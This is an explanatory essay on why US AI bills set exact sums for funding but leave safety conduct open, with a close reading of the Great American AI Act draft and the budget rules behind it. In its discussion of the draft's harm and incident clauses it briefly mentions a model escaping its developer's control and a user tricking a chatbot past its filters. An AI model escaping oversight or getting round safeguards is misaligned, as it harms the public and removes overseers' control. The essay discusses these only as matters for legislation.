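# Why AI legislation stays vague on harms yet precise on subsidies

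## The parts of an AI law

Artificial intelligence (AI) legislation funds, encourages and restricts the development and use of AI systems. Its funding provisions include research grants, tax credits and budgets for the agencies that test AI models. Its safety provisions require companies to assess the dangers of their systems, report accidents or prevent certain kinds of harm. The European Union passed a general AI statute, the AI Act, in 2024. The US Senate was still working on a federal framework in September 2026.

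Most of the text in an AI law falls into four kinds of provision. A funding provision grants, authorizes or forgoes public money. An invented example is "Congress authorizes $40 million for university research on AI safety in fiscal year 2028." (Authorizing only permits spending up to that sum; a separate act, an appropriation, supplies the money.) A duty requires a company or public body to do something or not to do it: "A developer shall test each model before releasing it." A delegation transfers a policy decision from the legislature to someone else, such as an agency, a court or a body that writes technical standards: "The Secretary of Commerce shall decide which tests a developer must run." A penalty sets the punishment for breaking a duty: "A developer that skips a required test shall pay up to $1 million." Discretion is lawyers' term for the range of choices a law leaves to whoever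 carries it out. In these examples the Secretary has a great deal of discretion, and the penalty has no practical effect until the Secretary has chosen the tests.

### Rules and standards

"Report within 72 hours" is a rule, while "take reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, so a company that must report within 72 hours can easily tell whether it has complied. A judge or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards, when deciding whether what the company did was good enough.

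Working out the right content of a rule before publishing it can take years of study. A standard is quick to write, but every company then has to work out what a court would accept, and the court has to work it out again in each dispute. To compare the two with invented figures, suppose an agency would spend $3 million to find the right safety test, after which each developer would spend $50,000 on checking that it complies. Under a standard, the agency spends nothing in advance, but each developer spends $400,000 on lawyers and engineers. With five developers, the rule costs $3.25 million in total and the standard $2 million. With twenty, the rule costs $4 million and the standard $8 million. The rule becomes cheaper once there are nine developers. These totals leave out the effect on behavior, which also matters because companies are more likely to act on a rule they can look up than to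 guess correctly at a standard that a court will fill in later.

The hard part of writing a rule is working out what it should require, so short and simple rules can take very little effort. A 72-hour deadline is much easier to write than a testing protocol that catches dangerous models and lets safe ones through.

Specific rules also go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that developers fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. A legislature that wrote this into a statute would have to amend it when engineers found a better technique. The paper's example at the other extreme is the principle that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", which no new technique will make obsolete. The paper finds that specific rules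 give developers more certainty and are easier for regulators to enforce, but that they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and a drafter can choose a different point on it for each requirement in the same law.

A standard can be more detailed than a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behavior from when it gets that detail. A flat ban on models above a certain size would be a crude rule, while a court applying "reasonable care" might in time draw fine distinctions between a chatbot for children, a coding tool and a system that designs proteins.

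### Specificity, and five questions about a duty

Rules and standards describe single clauses, while specificity describes a whole statute. It is the share of the statute's policy questions that the legislature answers in the text itself. *Legislating for Litigation*, a law review article on how Congress divides enforcement between courts and agencies, illustrates the idea with a ban on sex discrimination at work. The legislature could specify whether the ban protects independent contractors, whether religious institutions are exempt, whether the discrimination must be intentional, and whether an employer may use affirmative action to correct an imbalance. A legislature that writes only "discrimination" leaves all four questions for a court or agency to answer later, instead of making the policy itself.

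A share depends on a list of questions, and two readers may draw up different lists. Scholars who compare large numbers of statutes usually count words instead. *Legislating for Litigation* counts the words in major federal regulatory laws passed between 1947 and 2008, but only in passages that set out provisions such as prohibitions, requirements, exemptions and definitions. More words narrow discretion only on average, since a long clause can also confuse matters and so widen it. For a single AI bill, a list of questions is the better tool because anyone can check it against the text.

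A law can look more specific than it is because it sets out detailed procedures or because other parts of it are detailed. Congress can order an agency to consult other officials, hold hearings and finish by a certain date, and still leave it free to decide what companies must do. The US tax code is a standard example of exact drafting, but *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) reports that a committee of New York tax lawyers counted 550 places where Congress told the Treasury to write regulations on a particular point.

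It therefore helps to take a duty apart and ask five questions of it. Here is an invented duty of a type that could appear in a US bill:

| Question | Text of the invented duty | Exact or open? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty cover? | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Exact |
| What harm counts? | One incident that kills 50 or more people or destroys more than $1 billion of property | Exact |
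| What conduct is enough? | "Reasonable care" to prevent that harm | Open |
| Who decides? | A federal court, in a suit by the Attorney General | Exact |
| What follows a breach? | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Exact |

The legislature has settled four of the duty's five parts. It has left open the conduct standard, which fixes how much care or risk reduction is enough. This is the part a company's engineers most need to know. Without it, they can't tell from the duty how many tests they must run, or whether the company may release a model that fails a test if it adds a filter.

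An exact threshold can still be a poor measure of risk. The first row counts the calculations a developer performs in training a model, and recent US bills call a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations a frontier model. The EU AI Act uses a tenth of that, 10^25, to identify the general-purpose models it treats as posing systemic risk. Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for its risk. Any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and lawmakers may have to change it as the technology changes. However, developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because they can estimate the size of a training run before starting it.

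Current proposals in Congress divide along the same five questions. In September 2026 senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That plan names the official who may demand evidence but defines the required conduct only as "reasonable". The same week, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The coalition did not say what the standards should contain.

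### Four ways to leave a question open

People, including judges, often call any unclear law "vague" or "ambiguous". *Replacing the Flawed Chevron Standard* criticizes US courts for using "ambiguity" to cover vagueness and generality as well. The differences affect who gets to settle what the law leaves open.

A word is ambiguous when it has a few separate meanings. *Vagueness Avoidance* (Johnson, 2024) gives the example of "blue", which can describe a color or a mood. In an AI law, "release" might mean publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or letting customers use it through a website. Context often shows which meaning the drafters intended.

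A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Johnson's example is "tall": a man of seven feet is tall and a man of five feet is not, but a man of five feet ten is a borderline case. Among professional basketball players, the borderline moves up to around six feet eight but does not disappear. The clear cases form the word's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. "Reasonable care" is vague in this way, since a developer could run no safety tests, three, or three hundred, and no clear number makes the care reasonable. The phrase is also what Johnson calls contestable, because applying it requires a value judgment. People who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about how much risk its maker may impose on others.

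Drafters regard ambiguity and vagueness differently. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, calls ambiguity a disease in legal drafting but says vagueness is often useful, because a word like "prompt" can cover many situations that no one listed. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* explains that ambiguity can also be deliberate.

Silence is the absence of any text on a question. For example, a statute might require "developers" to test their models but not mention a company that downloads someone else's model and retrains it. The drafters may have wanted to exempt that company, or may never have thought of it, and the first court or agency to face such a case has to choose between these readings.

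In an explicit delegation, the legislature deliberately leaves a question open and names someone to answer it. Hickman and Wildermuth give an example from the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Congress told the health department to set criteria for certifying insurance plans and listed eight that it had to include. Other delegations are far more general. The Clean Water Act of 1972 allows the head of the environmental agency to issue whatever regulations are necessary to carry out the job. The same act also contains a specific delegation, which orders the agency to determine what quantities of spilled oil are harmful. Specific delegations usually require the agency to act. In the data behind *Legislating for Litigation*, 78 percent of them were mandatory, compared with 32 percent of the general ones.

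The distinction between an unclear word and a delegation has become more important in US law since 2024. For forty years, courts had treated an ambiguous statute as an implied delegation and accepted any reasonable reading by the responsible agency. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Ambiguity alone no longer gives an agency discretion, but an agency still has it where Congress has granted it. The Court's examples include laws that let an agency regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". So it matters whom such a word applies to. "The Secretary shall set reasonable testing requirements" most naturally gives the choice to an agency, but "A developer shall take reasonable care", in a law without any clause on regulations, leaves it to the judge who hears the first case.

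The US Constitution limits how vague a law with penalties can be. Courts may strike down such a law, even if it imposes only civil fines, when ordinary people cannot tell what it punishes or when its wording invites arbitrary enforcement. Johnson shows that judges usually save the law instead by narrowing it to conduct its wording clearly covers. Under a "reasonable care" duty, that conduct would probably include running no safety tests, but a developer that ran most of the usual tests would have a much better argument that it had not clearly violated the duty.

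### From bill to sanction

In the United States, a federal safety duty starts as a bill, which a House or Senate committee examines and amends. Many bills go no further. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, the bill becomes a statute. If the statute contains a delegation, an agency may begin rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding rules. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and publishes a final version, which companies can challenge in court. Once the duty is in force, officials who suspect a breach open an investigation and demand documents or testimony. If they prove their case or the company settles, the company faces a sanction, such as a fine or an order to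 change its conduct. The meaning of "reasonable care" can be made more specific at every step, from the committee that adds a definition to the judge who decides the case.

Congress can also leave steps out. It chose three routes in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It relied on lawsuits by the Attorney General to address discrimination in voting. It let agencies write rules, hold hearings and cut off money to address discrimination in programs with federal funding. It allowed both private individuals and the Attorney General to sue over discrimination in employment, but denied the responsible agency the power to make substantive rules, so the courts largely had to decide what the ban meant.

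Legislators can be exact, then, about money and about most parts of a duty. They can specify a sum, a recipient and a year, as well as a number of operations, a number of deaths and the size of a fine. But to define how much safety is enough, they often write only "reasonable", "adequate" or "acceptable". The puzzle is why they leave that question open when they are willing to put exact figures on so much else.

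## How exact AI laws are about money and about harm

A single well-chosen clause can make any law look precise or vague, so checking whether AI laws are exact about money and open-ended about safety requires looking at many of them. Three research groups have sorted large collections of American AI laws and bills. They found that Congress has mostly funded and studied AI, has rarely told companies what their systems must achieve, and usually deals with a risk in a few sentences. None of them compared the wording of funding provisions with the wording of duties. Reading one recent bill clause by clause allows that comparison on a small scale. The bill is more exact about money than about safety, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

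### What Congress enacted from 2020 to 2025

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* is a two-part analysis of 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The documents come from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. Each is a whole law or an AI-related part of a longer law, so one long act can supply twenty or more. Annotators tagged each document by the area of AI use it addresses, the government strategy it adopts, the risks and harms it covers, and the incentives it creates for compliance.

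All but 36 of the documents in the collection come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that authorize US military spending. The other 36 come from 19 laws, some mainly about subjects such as energy conservation or airport operations. One typical provision gives the Defense Department's chief AI officer 90 days to design a pilot program that uses AI to manage aerial refueling. The deadline is exact, but the duty falls on an official and has little to do with protecting the public from AI.

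The most common strategies in the 147 documents are government studies, government support, evaluations, meetings of interested parties, and orders to write further governance documents. Performance requirements, which place concrete demands on AI systems, are rare. The Emerging Technology Observatory also found that about twice as many documents address risks (such as weak security or unreliability) as address harms (such as injury or damage to infrastructure). Incentives for compliance appeared so seldom that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

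These counts suggest that, up to early 2025, federal safety duties for AI companies were mostly missing rather than vague. Congress had passed too few to work out what share were open-ended.

The counts are limited evidence of how exact laws are about money. The tag "government support" records that a law offers support, whether or not it names a sum. One document with this tag, from the 2021 defense act, lets the Secretary of Defense make grants for teaching students in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps. It lists twelve subjects, including AI and robotics, and allows the Secretary to add others. Rules on evaluations also mix exact and open parts. The same act orders the head of the Coast Guard to assess uncrewed vessels and satellite tracking and to report within a year, then every two years, but it lets the Coast Guard decide how good a system must be to be worth using.

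### How much detail the texts give to each risk

A second study measured detail directly. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents from the same archive, with their last major activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The team, based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a list of 24 AI risks and gave each document a score from 1 to 3 for each risk:

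| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the risk |
| 2 | A brief mention, of a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against the risk |
| 3 | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the scores. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with human experts on six documents, a small test given that the model then scored hundreds.

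For each risk, the study reports what share of the documents that mention it reach the top score. That share is below half for all 23 risks that appear in the collection. No document mentions the remaining risk, the welfare and rights of AI systems. The share is highest for exposure to toxic content, at 45 percent (17 of 38 documents), followed by 43 percent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. For AI with dangerous capabilities, it is 33 percent. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems are mentioned most often, but only 22 percent of the documents that mention them (73 of 332) cover them in detail. The study's figures for all the risks add up to 2,628 mentions, of which 796, or about 30 percent, reach the top score.

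The pattern is different across sectors. Of the documents that mention public administration or national security, 68 to 69 percent describe in detail how to govern AI there. For finance and health care, the share is about 39 percent. Federal texts are thus much more detailed about the government's own use of AI than about most private uses. This fits the Georgetown count, in which many provisions instruct the Pentagon. It suggests that part of the contrast between money and safety may come from whom a provision addresses, since Congress can give federal agencies detailed orders without first deciding how private companies should run their businesses.

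One reason not to read these scores as a measure of vague law is that the collection mixes enacted texts with proposals, executive orders and agency documents. A sponsor who expects a bill to fail can fill it with strict, detailed duties without consequence, or leave it as a one-page statement of concern. The scores therefore show what federal documents cover, and Hung and colleagues describe them as a measure of attention.

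The second is that the scale gives higher scores for length and explicit procedures. A page about the "reasonable" steps a developer should take could score 3, while a single sentence that bans a product outright could score 2. The researchers say that brevity may reflect a deliberate preference for flexibility, or may be symbolic, acknowledging a risk without creating anything enforceable. Length and specificity alone, they add, cannot show which. They also describe documents that order an agency to write a plan for managing security vulnerabilities but give no criteria for judging the plan. Such an order is open-ended in the same way as "reasonable care", because the agency can hardly tell when it has done enough.

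### Bills about task forces, and the missing budgets

Most AI lawmaking in the United States takes place in the states. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, of which 1,564 were state bills and 240 federal. The researchers used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and then combined the resulting topics into seven themes. A bill could belong to more than one theme.

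| Theme | State bills | Federal bills |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 45 |
| AI task forces | 409 | 122 |
| Consumer protection and regulation of AI systems | 288 | 31 |
| AI and education | 277 | 58 |
| AI and health | 170 | 19 |
| AI and law enforcement | 133 | 11 |
| Social media safety | 96 | 10 |

About half of the 240 federal bills concern task forces, which study AI and report back. Only 31, or 13 percent, belong to the theme that contains most of the general duties on companies, such as audits, impact assessments and notices to consumers, compared with 18 percent of state bills. A task-force bill leaves the decision about how much safety to require of companies to a later bill, while a "reasonable care" duty leaves it to a court.

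These figures show what bills are about, but the method is a poor guide to how exact they are. For the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, the researchers kept only the passages around their AI keywords, which averaged 23 percent of the text. That makes a long bill's subject easier to identify, but it may discard a definition or a fine that appears elsewhere.

Pham and colleagues also check whether a bill's definitions are circular. They draw the definitions as a network, with an arrow from each term to the terms its definition relies on, and search for loops. In the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, they found three definitions that refer to one another in a circle. Some loops need only a small correction, but others leave a loophole. A long list of definitions makes a bill look precise, but it can therefore add to the uncertainty about whom the bill covers.

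The study cannot compare provisions on money with provisions on safety because it excluded about 89 bills with budget-related words in their titles, on the grounds that such bills cover many subjects and differ in kind from the rest. This was sensible for a study of themes, but it removed many of the provisions that the comparison would need.

A direct test would compare funding provisions and duties from the same laws, using the same questions for both. Two readers would answer separately to show how often they disagreed, and the results for enacted laws would be reported separately from those for proposals. None of these three studies did this or examined whether detailed duties protect people better than open-ended ones.

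### Five questions for the Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, suits a small version of the test because it combines safety duties for frontier developers with programs on the workforce, education, cybersecurity and research. Jay Obernolte is a Republican and Lori Trahan a Democrat in the House of Representatives. The safety duties and the programs may have had different drafters, however. Several workforce clauses refer to public comments gathered under section 101, which in this draft contains only definitions, so someone probably copied those clauses from another bill.

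The draft's main safety duties fall on large frontier developers. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own written plan for managing catastrophic risk. Twice a year it must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a federal license, to judge whether that plan and the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The five questions from the previous section give these answers:

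| Question | Answer in the draft | Exact or open? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the duties cover? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Exact |
| What harm counts? | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three listed ways | Mostly exact |
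| What conduct is enough? | Mitigation that makes the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Open |
| Who decides? | Licensed auditors, a federal center that licenses them, the commerce secretary and the courts | Names exact, division of work partly open |
| What follows a breach? | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | Exact |

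The revenue thresholds leave out well-funded developers that have little revenue. Some lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model, apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained a very large model, but had not yet sold anything, would be exempt from both these duties and the heavier ones.

**Harm.** Obernolte and Trahan's draft lists three ways a model can cause a catastrophe: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and escaping the control of its developer or user. The draft's numbers are clear, but they define a risk rather than an event, so applying them is much less certain than counting the dead after an accident. Before a model is released, someone has to predict whether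 it could foreseeably injure more than 50 people, and the draft also requires the risk to be "material".

**Conduct.** Acceptable mitigation is mitigation "adequate to ensure" that anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. One natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values. Write *B* for the expected benefits, *p* for the probability of a catastrophe and *L* for the loss it would cause. The mitigation is then acceptable if

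*B* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. The result changes at 4 percent, but auditors have no record of similar catastrophes that would help them distinguish 3 percent from 5. The draft also provides no method for comparing deaths with revenue and no rule on whether a company's profits count as benefits.

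Suppose everyone agrees that the probability is 1 percent and that a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard would save $2.5 billion in expected losses, but the draft's definition does not require it because the model already passes. A common American test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, would normally require the safeguard because it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The draft's definition also allows more profitable models to carry more risk, because their larger benefits offset a larger expected loss.

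Auditors must also assess mitigation separately for each of the three categories of catastrophe. If each category carried an expected loss of $15 billion, a model with $20 billion in benefits would pass all three assessments, although its total expected loss would be $45 billion. The general definition refers to the model's overall level of catastrophic risk, which suggests using the total. An agency or a court would have to choose between the two readings.

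The draft puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, in charge of licensing auditors. Applicants must propose their own tests and methods, and the center's director may license only those whose plans are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The commerce secretary may, but does not have to, issue regulations with thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk, and this power expires three years after enactment. Developers must hire a licensed auditor within one year of enactment, but the draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules.

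A violation that lasts 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million, but the penalty applies mainly to procedural breaches. The draft's most important standard, acceptable mitigation, has no fine directly attached to it. Under the section on audits, a developer can be fined for failing to hire an auditor, give it access, file a report after the audit or keep records, or for misrepresenting facts in that report. A developer whose auditor finds its safeguards inadequate must state what it has done in response, "if any", but ignoring the auditor's advice is not on the list of punishable breaches. A developer that refused to act would still face some legal risk, because the center could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance with the section.

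Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which may encourage them to write vague ones. It is much harder for the government to prove that a company failed to run "appropriate tests" than that it skipped one of 40 named tests it had promised to run before each release. The audits and any federal rules on the quality of frameworks would encourage developers to be more specific, but how strongly depends on rules that no one has written yet.

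### The same draft's money

The draft is at its most exact when it authorizes money for government offices. Its first two titles, on frontier AI and the workforce, contain eleven authorizations with a stated sum:

| Purpose | Sum | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including its work on the safety duties | $100 million a year | 2027 to 2029 |
| Employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI | $18 million | 2026 to 2030 |
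| Prize competition for measuring how well AI can automate work | $7 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Voluntary sharing of company data on AI use | $7 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Hiring up to 20 experts at the Labor Department | $6 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Prize competition for forecasting AI's effects on jobs | $6 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Standards for workforce data | $3 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Help for states in updating lists of in-demand occupations | $3 million | 2026 to 2030 |
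| Public comments and workshops | $2 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Study of aid for workers displaced by AI | $1 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Report on using the new data to choose grant recipients | $500,000 | 2026 to 2030 |

The center would receive up to $300 million over three years, and the ten workforce items total $53.5 million. Obernolte and Trahan specify half a million dollars for a single report but don't quantify the risk that a model may pose to the public.

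The contrast has limits, because very little of the money in the table is a subsidy in the ordinary sense. Most of it pays for federal staff, data and studies. By far the largest item funds the office that would license the auditors and help define "acceptable". In this draft, the exact sum and the open standard are parts of one plan, in which Congress would pay an agency to work out details it had not settled itself.

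The provisions that look most like subsidies often specify no amount. In these titles, the awards to outsiders have no dollar figures, except for the prize competitions and the grants that may accompany one of them. The awards without figures include funding to develop school curricula on AI, scholarships for students, and support for universities with little federal research money. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, would run these programs, in several cases "through new or existing programs". That wording lets it use money it already has, but a university reading the bill cannot tell whether a program will be worth $1 million or $100 million.

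These provisions specify who may apply and how long awards can last, but leave the amounts to the foundation. To qualify for the university program, an institution must have ranked, on average, outside the top 100 in federally funded research spending over the previous three years. A student scholarship can last up to five years, while a fellowship for a professional who wants to teach must last between 180 days and one year. Up to eight community colleges or technical schools can become "Centers of AI Excellence".

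A cybersecurity program in the third title leaves even more undecided. It would give grants to people who maintain critical open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which software is critical, how to measure wide use, and the size and duration of each grant. The agency would have 90 days to write these rules. This funding provision sets an exact deadline but leaves the amount open, which is close to the reverse of the pattern under test.

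Other clauses rule out new money. The draft creates an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department but authorizes no additional funds for it, so the department would have to draw on its existing budget for training and research. The same ban applies to new questions about AI in federal surveys and to a project that tracks how workers move between occupations. Zero is an exact figure, but it doesn't show how much the government will spend on the work.

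The money clauses also use the word "reasonable." The center may charge auditors and large developers "reasonable fees" to recover its costs, but the fees may not exceed those costs, which an accountant could check. The definition of acceptable mitigation has no comparable check, because it requires weighing predicted benefits against predicted risks.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 specifies a dollar amount for each year of its subsidies to chip manufacturers. Some other funding provisions leave the amount to an agency.

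### Duties as exact as a budget line

AI legislation can also be exact about what developers must do and when. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. It must also publish any significant change to its framework within 30 days and keep the unredacted report of any audit for at least five years.

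The draft is less clear about which events start the clock. It counts three things as critical safety incidents: unauthorized access to a model's weights or their theft or alteration, loss of control of the model, and a failure of its risk-mitigation measures. It sets no minimum level of harm for any of them. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving an answer that its filters should have blocked, a safeguard has arguably failed. Read literally, the clause might require a report on every such case, which could mean thousands a week for a popular product. A narrower reading would cover only failures that matter for catastrophic risk, but developers would have to guess which ones those are. Under either reading, the exact deadline is little help to a company that doesn't know whether it has had an incident.

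The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, defines more clearly when a platform must act. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also requires online platforms to give victims a way to request the removal of such images. A valid request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person did not consent to its publication, and contact details. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against platforms that don't comply.

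This duty settles the question that the Great American AI Act draft leaves open. The platform knows which image it must remove and by when, and an investigator can check whether the image is still there at hour 49. Such a rule is possible partly because removing the image directly ends the harm the victim reported, or at least stops that copy from spreading further on the platform. A frontier model developer has no equivalent action to take, because it can run every test on a list and still release a model that later helps someone build a weapon.

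An exact deadline also has drawbacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the act passed that 48 hours would often be too short to check whether a request was genuine, so platforms would delete lawful material.

Congress set a time limit for platforms to remove a reported image at a known address, but it required "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. The drafters could not say in advance how many copies there would be or how hard they would be to find, so they used "reasonable," a word that also appears in many AI safety duties.

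## Why funding provisions carry exact figures and what they leave open

The drafters of the Take It Down Act could write "reasonable efforts" because no rule of Congress required a number. Drafters of funding provisions have less freedom, because officials and analysts need figures at several points between the first draft and the first payment. They would need them even if no politician wanted credit for a grant. The procedures that require these figures demand much less detail about what the money is for, who receives it and on what terms.

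### Why spending needs a number

The US Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. An agency therefore needs an act of Congress to spend money, and the act normally fixes how much. In a draft spending bill for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposes $590 million for the International Trade Administration, an office that promotes US exports. The office could spend at most $294,300 on official representation abroad and at most $65,000 on each passenger car it buys there. The same sentence of the bill describes the main purpose of the $590 million as "necessary expenses for international trade activities", which leaves the office to decide what is necessary.

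A second law, the Antideficiency Act, forbids federal officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated, or from signing most contracts before the money is available. An official who knowingly and willfully breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. Officials can obey such a law only if they know the limit, so an appropriation of "adequate funds" would be close to unworkable. Congress makes some appropriations without a ceiling, mostly for payments such as benefits and tax refunds, where a formula in another law determines the amount.

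The figures for particular programs often appear outside the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) explains that Congress generally appropriates the foundation's money in a few large accounts and gives directions about programs in committee reports and explanatory statements. Even so, these figures matter to agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for a 2027 bill, treats any item with a dollar amount as a separate program, and the committee expects a thorough explanation from an agency that wants to move money between programs.

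Supporters of a program have good reason to want a figure in the bill, because a program without one has weaker protection. The Federation of American Scientists compared the AI provisions in Congress's 2023 spending bills and found some with figures and some without. The House bill offered the National Science Foundation up to $20 million for research on making AI systems explainable, while the Senate committee only encouraged the foundation to study AI transparency.

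Legislators can set an exact funding figure without knowing much about how much money is needed. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, the figure in the Great American AI Act draft. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

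The bill went forward with a round $20 million, even though the right budget was uncertain. When the right level of safety was uncertain, Obernolte and Trahan had instead written "acceptable" in their draft. A wrong budget is also easier to correct, because Congress revisits it every year.

### Cost estimates for grants and for duties

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. When a bill authorizes a stated sum, CBO generally assumes that Congress will later appropriate it and estimates how quickly the agency receiving the money would spend it. Obernolte's bill covers fiscal years 2027 to 2032, so CBO would start from $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total.

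Congress can also authorize "such sums as may be necessary" instead of a specific amount. Budget analysts then have to estimate the amount themselves, and the sponsors lose control of a number that their opponents will quote. Cost estimates therefore give sponsors a reason to specify an exact amount, but don't require them to.

CBO also estimates what a safety duty would cost the government, such as the salaries of the people who read developers' reports, but the bill itself doesn't need to include a figure for the duty. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO must also say whether new duties on private companies would cost them more than a threshold, now about $200 million a year. This compliance cost is the closest thing to a required figure, and no one has to state how much harm the duty should prevent.

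An open conduct standard also makes the compliance cost hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty of reasonable care covers ten developers and that a safety engineer costs $400,000 a year. If reasonable care takes five engineers at each company, the duty costs $20 million a year, far below the threshold. If it takes a hundred, the duty costs $400 million a year, well above the threshold. When CBO cannot make a reasonable estimate, the 1995 act allows it to say so, and the bill can still proceed.

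Funding provisions need exact figures because the government pays the grants, and a grant officer has to know the amount before paying it. By contrast, companies bear the cost of complying with a duty of reasonable care, and a court can decide years later whether a developer met it.

### Budget reconciliation

Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome delaying tactics, but budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that Congress had used reconciliation twice in the current two-year term by September 2026. The process starts with a budget resolution, in which Congress tells certain committees how much to change spending, revenue or the deficit over a set number of years. The committees have to meet those targets with provisions whose effects analysts can count in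 dollars.

The Senate's Byrd rule then restricts what else the bill may contain. A senator can object to a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A grant for AI research would easily pass this test. A duty on developers to take reasonable care would probably fail it, even if backed by fines, because the revenue from fines would be incidental to the aim of preventing harm. A party with a narrow majority can thus use reconciliation to fund AI but hardly to regulate AI companies. This rule by itself explains some of the difference between how Congress legislates on AI funding and on AI safety.

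Legislators sometimes attach a policy to funding to make it look more like a budget provision. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband funds, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *The Great American AI Act* (Stringer, 2026) explains that the draft bill of the same name now contains a narrower, three-year version. As an ordinary bill, it would need the usual Senate majority.

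The reconciliation law that Congress passed in July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, did include money for AI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, lists two sums:

- $150 million for the Department of Energy to clean, curate and structure scientific data for use by AI systems
- $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to speed up national security missions through AI

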